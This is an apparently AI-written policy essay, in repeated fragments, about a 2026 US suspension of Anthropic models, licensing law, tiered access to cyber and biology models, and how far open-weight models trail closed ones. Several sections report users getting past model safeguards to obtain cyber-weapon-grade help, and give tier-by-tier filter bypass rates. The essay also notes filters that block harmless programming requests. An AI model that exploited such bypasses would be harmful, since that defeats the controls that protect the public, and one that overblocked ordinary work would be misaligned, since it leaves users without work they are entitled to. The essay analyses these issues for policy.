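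*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the White House now decides who gets new models early. The evidence is stronger for Mythos 5, where the government approved which American organisations could regain access, than for GPT-5.6. OpenAI said only that it had told officials who the GPT-5.6 partners were, which could mean that officials chose them, vetoed some or just received a list. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that nobody has published the selection criteria.

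A bank that gets a powerful model two weeks before its competitors can use the head start to develop products as well as to repair its software. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials favoured the organisations with the most important systems to protect or those with the best connections. The think tank imagines an administration giving one political party a new model before an election and denying it to the other. It has no evidence that anyone has done this, but such favouritism would be hard to detect if the list of recipients were secret.

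### A secret framework and a voluntary accord

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from three people who spoke to Axios. According to a summary of the Axios report in The Blaze, a conservative outlet (*Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI*, 2026), the review covers closed models and exempts openly released ones. Government testers would use a new model in a secure setting, and the developer's employees would have limited use of it for 30 days.

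The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so both articles express one person's opinion. He has a good argument in the case of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI waited for permission that no law required it to seek. It is less clear how far the description fits later models, because a company could still decline the review, and outsiders don't know what officials would do if it did.

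Six companies had meanwhile signed a separate, non-binding accord with the administration on controlling their own models. On 3 December their representatives met the president's AI task force and set the first deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
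| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including checks that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. An external auditor could make a developer's claims about its safeguards more credible, which would have helped in June. But the deadlines concern how companies supervise their models and do not settle who may use a model or when the government may withdraw it.

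### Was Fable 5 unusually dangerous?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the officials' case. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get round the safeguards and obtain results as serious as a working cyber weapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he said it refused. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

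Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and gave access only to routine defensive work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same software flaws when the company gave them the same tasks. For the most serious result, all eight models tested matched Fable 5, including an older, smaller Anthropic model and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order could not have kept the demonstrated ability from foreigners, because a Chinese model already offered it.

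More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted a security researcher who reviewed the findings as saying that the Amazon team had asked what "normal defenders would ask". Critics quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said the order had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems.

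The comparison with other models is strong evidence about the tasks in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what else a user might have got from Fable 5 by the same route. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and had a great deal of money at stake. Officials had reason to take any gap in the safeguards seriously, because only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. However, the government has published no evidence that the weakness extended to more dangerous tasks, and Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, CAISI, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

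The dispute also had a political background. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two were in court over it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. The security concern may still have been sincere, since the report that prompted the order came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. But this background makes it harder for outsiders to take the government's judgement on trust.

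Anthropic complained that nobody had set out the rules or the evidence, but it did not object to government control as such. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. OpenAI's public objection was milder. Altman regretted the delay to GPT-5.6 but said the company was working with the government to end it.

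### What the restrictions cost, and what they could have prevented

| Model | Who lost or waited for access | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The public | 12 June | 1 July | 19 |
| Mythos 5 | US organisations approved first | 12 June | 26 June | 14 |
| Mythos 5 | Other partners, including foreign ones | 12 June | Still in talks on 30 June | At least 18 |
| GPT-5.6 | The public | 26 June (planned launch) | 8 July (approval) | 12 |

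Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use its older models and those of other companies, so they lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model, plus the trouble of switching. Businesses had more to do than individuals. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every internal tool that might send requests to the two models, check which foreign employees and contractors could reach them, and decide whether a substitute met their contracts and data rules.

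The shutdown stopped all uses of the models, so it stopped the same share of misuse as of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio therefore depends only on how much misusers and legitimate users each lost by having to use something else. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker using the reported weakness lost almost nothing, while an engineer with a long and difficult project lost a good deal, which would put the ratio near zero.

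Whether the shutdown was worth its cost depends heavily on whether attackers could get similar help elsewhere, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 million people used Fable 5, and each valued it at 50 cents a day more than the next best model. Over 19 days they lost $190 million. Suppose also that a serious cyberattack does $2 billion of damage. If attackers had no substitute, the shutdown was worth its cost only if the chance of such an attack during those 19 days would otherwise have been at least 9.5 per cent. If they could get 90 per cent of the same help elsewhere, that minimum rises to 95 per cent. If they could get all of it elsewhere, the shutdown would not have been justified at any level of danger.

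Officials acting within hours could not have known which of these applied. A pause of a day or two, while CAISI repeated the tasks on other models, would have been much easier to defend than one of 19 days. On the same figures, a two-day pause would have cost $20 million.

Withdrawing Mythos 5 was harder to justify than withdrawing Fable 5. Selected partners used Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws, so withdrawing it may have left some systems exposed for longer. The reported weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards, and the partners were already using Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards. Concern about foreign partners could explain the restriction, but officials did not publicly make that argument.

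Some of the burden on users continued after the order ended. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which an older model then answers. Anthropic says most of the newly blocked requests were never dangerous, though blocking more broadly may help protect against weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

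The limited launch of GPT-5.6 looks better on this test, although a 12-day wait would still cost $120 million at the same invented value per user. The wait disrupted no business processes, because nobody had built any around the model, and the partners could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had the same tool. This is the adaptation buffer that Toner describes, on a very small scale. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published what the partners found or repaired in those 12 days, so it is unknown whether they made use of the buffer.

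### What a licensing law would need

A law could give the government the power it used in June while limiting how officials use it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examined how American courts might treat such a law. They favour requiring approval for dangerous models, and one of them works at a research institute that campaigns for strict limits on AI. Their warnings about the legal obstacles are therefore more convincing than their confidence that a law could overcome those obstacles.

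The power to limit who may use AI models has to come from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise an agency before it decides matters of great economic and political importance. A general power over exports is a weak basis for deciding which AI models the public may use. Mark and Scher also warn that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI. Congress could deal with both problems by defining the power itself and letting an agency update the technical thresholds.

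Free speech is the next constraint. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text that people use it to write, but not its weights. The encryption cases leave the matter open, because the *Bernstein* ruling on source code is not binding. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow an approval system for releasing models if it includes proper procedures. Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend, since the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, concludes that a licensing system should include free-speech protections even though nobody knows whether weights count as speech. Following this advice would be sensible, because the protections would be a small burden compared with losing the whole system in court. The protections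 should include a ban on basing approval on the political content of a model's answers.

A developer is also entitled to fair procedure before the government takes away something the law gives it a right to. Mark and Scher consider this a small risk, but advise lawmakers to state exactly what right a developer has to build or release a model, and when that right begins. (They discuss the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states. The Fifth Amendment sets the equivalent rule for the federal government.)

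The Atlantic Council article turns these principles into specific proposals, most of which appear in the right-hand column below.

| Element | The June order | What a law could require |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Unpublished | Public definitions of the dangerous abilities and of how severe a weakness must be |
| Notice | Reportedly as little as 90 minutes | A fixed period before an order takes effect |
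| Evidence | Spoken, according to Anthropic | A written finding, sent to congressional committees within 48 hours |
| Appeal | Private negotiation | A set process for challenging or narrowing an order, with access to a court |
| Duration | Until officials withdrew it | 30 days, renewable only with new evidence |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | CAISI assesses the model, and the export bureau acts only on its written finding |

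The government can publish its criteria without revealing secret tests. De Mooy points out that the encryption rules stated a key length in bits, so companies knew which products needed a licence while the government's methods stayed classified. An AI law could similarly list the hacking tasks that trigger a review. Any AI threshold would need frequent revision, as the 40-bit limit did.

Anthropic and several partners are drafting a severity scale for weaknesses in safeguards. It would score how much a weakness adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The June dispute was about the first of these. Companies should not make the final decisions about a scale used to decide when the government may suspend their products, but officials could adopt the four measures and have CAISI apply them.

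One of the Atlantic Council proposals goes too far. It would require a finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before the government could suspend a model already in public use. Such a law would not prevent harm that happens too fast to stop once it begins. A better condition would be written evidence that the model gives users a specified dangerous ability they could not easily get elsewhere.

The law would also have to keep people willing to report problems. Amazon's researchers reported a weakness, and within days their report led to the shutdown of a product used around the world. Other researchers, and developers themselves, may hesitate to share findings that could lead to a sudden suspension. The Atlantic Council article therefore recommends that the threshold for review not depend on information companies volunteer. CAISI would need more money to do its own testing, and had no confirmed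 director when the article appeared.

Most of these protections are for developers, but the order placed the heaviest burden on their customers. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) criticises the lack of proportionate remedies. A law could require officials to consider narrower measures first, such as a deadline for repairing the safeguard, a temporary block on cybersecurity requests, or suspension only for users who have not proved who they are. Suspending only those users would require developers to identify their users, which Anthropic could not do well enough in June to comply with the order as written.

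## Vetting the users of AI models with hacking and biology skills

A developer that knows who its users are can give them different versions of the same model. Anthropic still does this with the successors to the two models in the June dispute. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only users the company has checked can access Mythos 5.2, while the public gets Fable 5.2, whose safeguards cover biology as well as hacking. Similarly, pharmacies keep mild painkillers on the open shelves and supply strong ones only on prescription.

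### Why hacking skills came first

A model that is good at finding flaws in programs helps software companies repair them and helps criminals use them to break in. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on "cyber ranges", which are practice networks for the model to attack. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, AISI reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both of its ranges, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts at one and 3 of 10 at the other, which no model had completed before. These results show that the model could carry out a whole simulated attack instead of only single steps. They don't show how often it could break into a well-defended target,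 because a practice network is easier to attack than a company whose security team is watching.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The prediction about comparable models looks plausible. On a test of multistage attacks, Anthropic lists scores of 61 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and 61.7 per cent for its own Mythos 5.1, though the two companies' scores come from different tasks. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved organisations too.

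### A head start for defenders

Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview to defenders first, a strategy called differential access. A developer that adopts it has three main options:

- Promote access: release the model openly, or encourage defenders to adopt it through early access, training or money. This suits models that add little to what attackers can already do.
- Manage access: give users more of the model's abilities if they pass stricter checks.
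- Deny by default: supply only a few defenders, or run the model on their behalf. This suits a model that would give ordinary criminals the skills of a government's hackers.

The choice depends on how capable the model is, how securely each defender could handle it and how many other people rely on that defender. A company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals can protect more patients by fixing one flaw than a single hospital can. But hospitals, schools and water utilities often attract attackers and have little money for security, and they are among the least able to pass strict checks. Start-ups and independent researchers may have the skill but no institution to vouch for them. Denying access to most defenders also leaves them unprepared if attackers steal the model or build an equivalent.

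Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos, began close to "deny by default". Anthropic named Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among its launch partners, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet its security requirements. The roughly 200 partners were well under 1 per cent of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expected to need the most advanced tools.

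Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious. But Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports only about 9,300 patches, or one for every 14 flaws. Both counts are rough, because the partners' figures come from just 33 organisations. Weaker models would also have found some of the flaws. Still, Anthropic described checking and repairing flaws as the bottleneck, so defenders may not have made full use of the adaptation buffer.

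In August Anthropic began offering some customers Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask it to write an attack. The service could reach many small firms that would never qualify for direct access. Its safety depends on customers scanning only their own code, because a list of flaws in somebody else's program would help an attacker.

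### What the tiers unlock

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, and set up three tiers, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, started in February with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

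| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, and individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations only | Practice attacks on systems they have permission to test |
| Anthropic, Specialized | A few organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | The fewest blocks |
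| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work, but not on the most powerful models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Practice attacks and specialised hacking models |

Programmers don't need approval for everyday work such as reviewing code or repairing known flaws. OpenAI says individuals who want Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, pay for a subscription, prove their identity and log in with a physical security key. The company also considers what they want the model for and how much they could improve security for others. Anthropic's Red Team applicants have to verify their business and use a login method that resists phishing.

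Both companies run the models on their own servers, so they can withdraw access by restoring the ordinary safeguards. OpenAI, for example, gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to add a security key or lose access. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and both companies monitor use. Anthropic still blocks Red Team users from releasing ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay.

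Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of 10 simulated attacks. Without verification, its filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team access, they blocked none, and 34 (68 per cent) succeeded. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that this is about the same as the 67.6 per cent success rate without any safeguards. For tasks like these, Anthropic therefore relies almost entirely on its initial check and later monitoring to stop a dishonest Red Team user.

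### Refusals and waiting times

The test used only attacks, so it doesn't show how often the filters block honest defenders, and there is little evidence on that. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* cites a wrongful refusal rate of around 0.5 per cent for one type of filter. It also estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85 per cent of queries. Both figures are averages, and a virologist might be affected in almost every conversation while most people might never be.

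On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards, which suggests that they hinder most scientists only slightly. Anthropic has a separate verification programme for life scientists whose work often triggers the safeguards, and has said that some projects in its rare-disease grants may be eligible for exemptions.

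Approval can take days or weeks. Anthropic aims to decide within seven business days, according to the version of its help page that covers the three tiers. What appears to be an earlier version gives a target of two. Red Team reviews may take a few weeks, but qualifying organisations get Defense access while they wait. These are targets, and nobody can measure the burden until the companies publish actual waiting times and refusal rates.

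An invented example shows why delay matters. Suppose 20,000 genuine organisations and 20 impostors apply for reduced safeguards. Each genuine applicant would gain $10,000 a year, and each impostor would do $5 million of harm. Suppose the checks stop 16 impostors, but also wrongly refuse 5 per cent of genuine applicants and keep the rest waiting for two weeks. The checks avoid $80 million of harm, while genuine applicants lose $10 million in the first year from refusals and about $7 million from delay. That is about $4.60 of harm avoided for each $1 of benefit lost. If half of the rejected impostors get equally good help elsewhere, the figure falls to about $2.30.

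### What the laboratory trial can and cannot show

A model can attack a computer directly, but in biology a person still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that this makes dangerous biological ability harder to recognise, because it is likely to grow gradually instead of crossing a clear line.

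The most direct evidence on novices is the randomised trial with 153 participants whose results Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict. About four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with about five (6.6 per cent) in the group that had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

The AI group did somewhat better on most of the tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced people's success or more than doubled it. Because so few participants finished the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the true completion rate.

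The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It can't show what later models do, or how much AI helps trained biologists, teams or people with more time. Successive models have scored higher on SecureBio's index of biological ability, which combines several tests, but a higher score doesn't prove that a model is more useful in a laboratory. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* cites a 2025 finding that leading models had more practical knowledge than 94 per cent of expert virologists, yet models from the same year gave novices no clear advantage on the trial's main measure. A new trial with current models would be more informative than another written test.

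### Different checks for different biological tools

Scientists also use specialised AI tools that predict how proteins behave or design new ones. Many of these tools pose little risk, so a single rule for all of them would burden researchers needlessly. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sort the tools into four levels of risk. Under their framework, users face fewer checks if the tool stays on the developer's server than if they download it.

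| Risk of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through the developer's server |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
| High | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

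If the model runs on the developer's own server, the developer can watch for unusual requests and cut off a user. But someone who has downloaded the model can remove its safeguards and pass it on.

To establish that a user is legitimate, the developer would check their email address or phone number and their affiliation with a relevant institution. For users who need a reason for access, it would also confirm their identity, perhaps by video call, and look for publications or other evidence of scientific work. For a specific project, it would examine the plans and might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague.

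A tool's risk depends first on whether someone could use it to make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. Carter and Butchello would consider rating a tool higher if its developer trained it on new laboratory data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. They acknowledge that many developers lack the expertise to assess risk fully. A developer that wants many users also has a reason to choose a low rating, so an outside review of the higher-risk tools would make the framework more reliable.

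### Borrowing from the banks

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that checking people works better than checking designs, because nobody can reliably predict from a new protein's design whether it is dangerous. Their model is the rules against money laundering, which make banks identify their customers and look for suspicious payments. They propose three layers of checks:

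1. A university, company or other research institution confirms who the scientist is and vouches for the proposed work. It can also sponsor a visitor or an independent researcher.
2. Software compares the tool's outputs with known pathogens and dangerous functions. If it flags one that does not fit the scientist's stated purpose, the developer can freeze the output until a person has reviewed it.
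3. The developer monitors use over time for patterns that do not match the stated purpose.

For example, after a review, a scientist working on influenza vaccines could keep producing designs that resemble viral proteins. Someone who had claimed to study an unrelated subject would face further questions if they produced the same designs. A person, not software, would decide whether to withdraw access. An institution that repeatedly vouched for people who broke the rules could lose access for all its staff.

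Feldman and colleagues also want developers to share lists of users they have excluded, so that someone who loses access to one tool can't move to another. This would make exclusion a much stronger deterrent, but a scientist wrongly accused by one company could lose every important tool in the field. Anyone put on a shared list should therefore get notice, access to the evidence and an independent appeal.

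They believe that scientists would barely notice the extra work because institutions already approve grants and experiments. This is plausible for a large university with a safety committee. But a small company would have to set up an approval process from scratch, and an institution that feared losing access might refuse to sponsor anyone it didn't already know.

### How far the comparison with medicine holds

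Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes are closer to a shop's customer checks than to prescriptions, because the companies mostly check strangers and then charge those they approve. A patient gets a prescription from a doctor rather than from the seller. The doctor usually knows the patient's history, in many countries earns nothing from the drug, and answers to a professional body that can end his career.

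OpenAI says a purchase doesn't guarantee approval. A developer also has reason to be careful, because an attack by an approved customer could damage its reputation or lead the government to intervene. But it earns revenue from a new customer immediately, while the harm from approving the wrong one is uncertain and falls partly on other people.

Doctors can be poor gatekeepers too. American doctors prescribed too many opioids in the 1990s, and many Australian doctors did not want to prescribe vapes. An AI developer can see how an approved user behaves and cut off access immediately, whereas a doctor seldom finds out what happens to the tablets.

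The university in Feldman and colleagues' proposal is more like a doctor, because it knows the applicant and does not sell the tool. But it gains when its researchers do, and no professional body disciplines it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers and oversee access. SecureBio also wants a national standard for access to advanced biological abilities, and calls Glasswing an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company's choice. It would probably be best for a public body to set the criteria and audit a sample of decisions, while developers and institutions handle individual applications. Government approval of every user would be slower and, as the secret selection of partners in June showed, could favour well-connected organisations.

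### Stolen accounts, privacy and excluded users

An attacker who can't pass a check may steal the account of someone who has. This is a form of diversion, and each approval adds another account worth stealing. A physical security key makes remote theft much harder, and OpenAI also limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved network addresses. Neither measure stops a dishonest employee. Employers can reduce that risk by limiting access to staff who need it, and developers can do so by supplying a finished repair instead of direct use of the model.

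Monitoring approved users can detect misuse, but it reduces their privacy. Anthropic keeps Mythos requests and answers for 30 days by default. These records would be valuable to a thief, because a security team's questions may reveal flaws it has not yet fixed and a biologist's may reveal an unpublished discovery. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies store the records on infrastructure they control while automated monitoring continues. Until then, some customers with existing agreements that Anthropic stores nothing can keep those agreements, which protects their secrets but leaves less evidence if someone misuses the model.

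Checks also tend to favour people in rich countries. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. A safety certificate required in one country may not exist in another. Feldman and colleagues would exclude anyone on any of several US government lists, so American foreign policy would affect who could do biological research elsewhere. Anthropic's Specialized tier raises a similar problem, because a power company outside the US has to accept a review involving the US government.

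Human reviewers could consider other evidence when an applicant lacks the usual documents. Free or cheap use through a developer's server would help scientists who can't afford powerful computers. For cybersecurity, OpenAI has committed $1 billion, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, and offers training and technical help to groups such as local governments, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. But individuals can't apply for Red Team or Daybreak Red access, so money doesn't help independent researchers who want either. Sponsorship, which Feldman and colleagues propose for biologists, could help these researchers if a software company or university agreed to vouch for them and share responsibility for misuse.

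## Openly released AI models and how long a restriction lasts

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, copy and run on their own computers. After release, its developer can't cut off a user or switch the model off, the way Anthropic can with Mythos 5.2. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability six months later, the developer can take down the download page and release a safer version, but it can't delete the copies people already have or make them install the new one.

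People who have the weights can also often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, therefore calls the risk of misuse from an open-weight model with dangerous abilities persistent and irreversible. It also lists benefits that exist because the developer no longer controls the model. A hospital, for example, could run an open-weight model without sending patients' data to anyone else. No supplier could change or withdraw the model, so the hospital could not lose it overnight the way businesses lost Fable 5 in June.

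A restriction on a hosted model keeps an ability from attackers only until another developer publishes a model with the same ability. Two organisations have measured how long that takes.

### How far open models trail

AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones suited to a data analyst with little security training to ones that usually require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a closed model released five months before it.

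AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI concluded from these results that the two open models trail closed models by four to seven months. That range understates V4-Pro's lag on the network attack, where it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind.

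Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general ability, using an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. The researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test scores. Their standard was lenient, because they counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. The average lag would have been six months if they had required the open model to have the higher score on the index itself.

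The gap may be even longer than six months. Open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, probably because their developers tune them more heavily to public questions. The index also leaves out models that companies keep to themselves. *How far behind are open models*, an estimate posted on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that some hosting companies may run open models badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

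The newest figure for hacking, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is a lag of six to seven months in October 2026 for Z.ai's later model GLM-5.3.

| Source | Ability | Open models covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking | Released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
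| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Best available, January 2023–October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available, January–May 2026 | 4 months |

AISI's estimate of the lag fell between 2025 and 2026, but the October figure comes from different tests, so we cannot tell whether the lag is still shrinking.

Open models can also be much less capable than closed ones even when the lag between them is short. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its biggest jumps in hacking ability, with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint test by CAISI and AISI in which Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind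 the leading models. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the April jump.

### Why a fixed ability gets cheaper

As Toner's comparison with uranium suggests, a rule meant to contain a particular ability has to cover more people each year, because the ability gets cheaper to match. Suppose matching it costs C at first and the cost falls by a factor of k each year. A group with a budget of B can afford it after t years, where:

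t = log(C ÷ B) ÷ log(k)

Suppose a dangerous AI ability costs $100 million to obtain at first and the cost falls tenfold a year. A company with $10 million has to wait one year, a group with $1 million two years, and a person with $10,000 four years. If the cost falls only threefold a year, each of them waits about twice as long. In these hypothetical cases, even a hundredfold difference in budget delays access by only about two to four years.

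Once one developer has trained a model and published its weights, everyone else pays only to run it. At advertised prices, a long run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. A restriction therefore lasts only until the fastest developer willing to publish catches up, which takes months, even if most people could not build such a model themselves for years.

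Hardware is not much of a barrier either. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. Toner had put that delay at a couple of years. She thinks export controls on advanced chips cannot stop someone with eight graphics cards in a basement, but could limit how many organisations build the largest computing clusters. Export controls could therefore keep restricting the newest models long after they had failed to contain the abilities of models from a year earlier.

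### Lasting control or a short delay

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang want to keep terrorists indefinitely from getting models that could help them cause a catastrophe. As Toner describes their plan, governments and companies would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into the models.

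Toner agrees that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people, but thinks trying to keep control indefinitely would require ever more surveillance and still fail. She would accept a limited delay before open release and use it to prepare. For hacking, she suggests training the operators of essential services, building the best models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, developing vaccines, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring disease. She offers these as examples and does not claim expertise in either field.

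Supporters of lasting control can reply that some defences take longer to build than the delay lasts. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but nobody can develop a new, broadly protective vaccine and build the factories to make it in seven months. If defences would otherwise come too late, a restriction that lasts an extra two years could save many lives even if it eventually fails.

But gaining two extra years would require every capable developer in every country to hold back, since one published model would end the delay. Toner's other way to gain time does not depend on competitors. If researchers can predict a dangerous ability before any model has it, defenders can start work earlier. The physical steps in an attack can also still be controlled after a model has spread, so screening DNA orders could remain useful for much longer than a limit on the model.

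The disagreement is partly about what "nonproliferation" means. Toner has found that many people who call for it want open releases delayed by a year or two, which is close to her own view. She does not think this is true of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who say plainly that they want to prevent access permanently.

### The case for open release

Some people oppose even a delay. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, wrote an early and influential version of their argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose AI model will do no harm, just as nobody can for a computer or a pen. In his view, the only way to prevent misuse is then to give the public a narrow service and keep the full model inside a few companies. If AI becomes very powerful, he expects the people inside those companies to gain an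 enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them. He also expects others to try to steal the weights or get jobs where they can use them, and to try to capture any licensing board that decides who may build the best models.

Howard also argues that openness improves defence, because many more experts can look for threats if they all have the full model. He would regulate dangerous uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and strengthen that infrastructure, instead of controlling models. For example, he says that securing every machine that prints DNA would be a big job, but a much smaller one than policing the world's computers.

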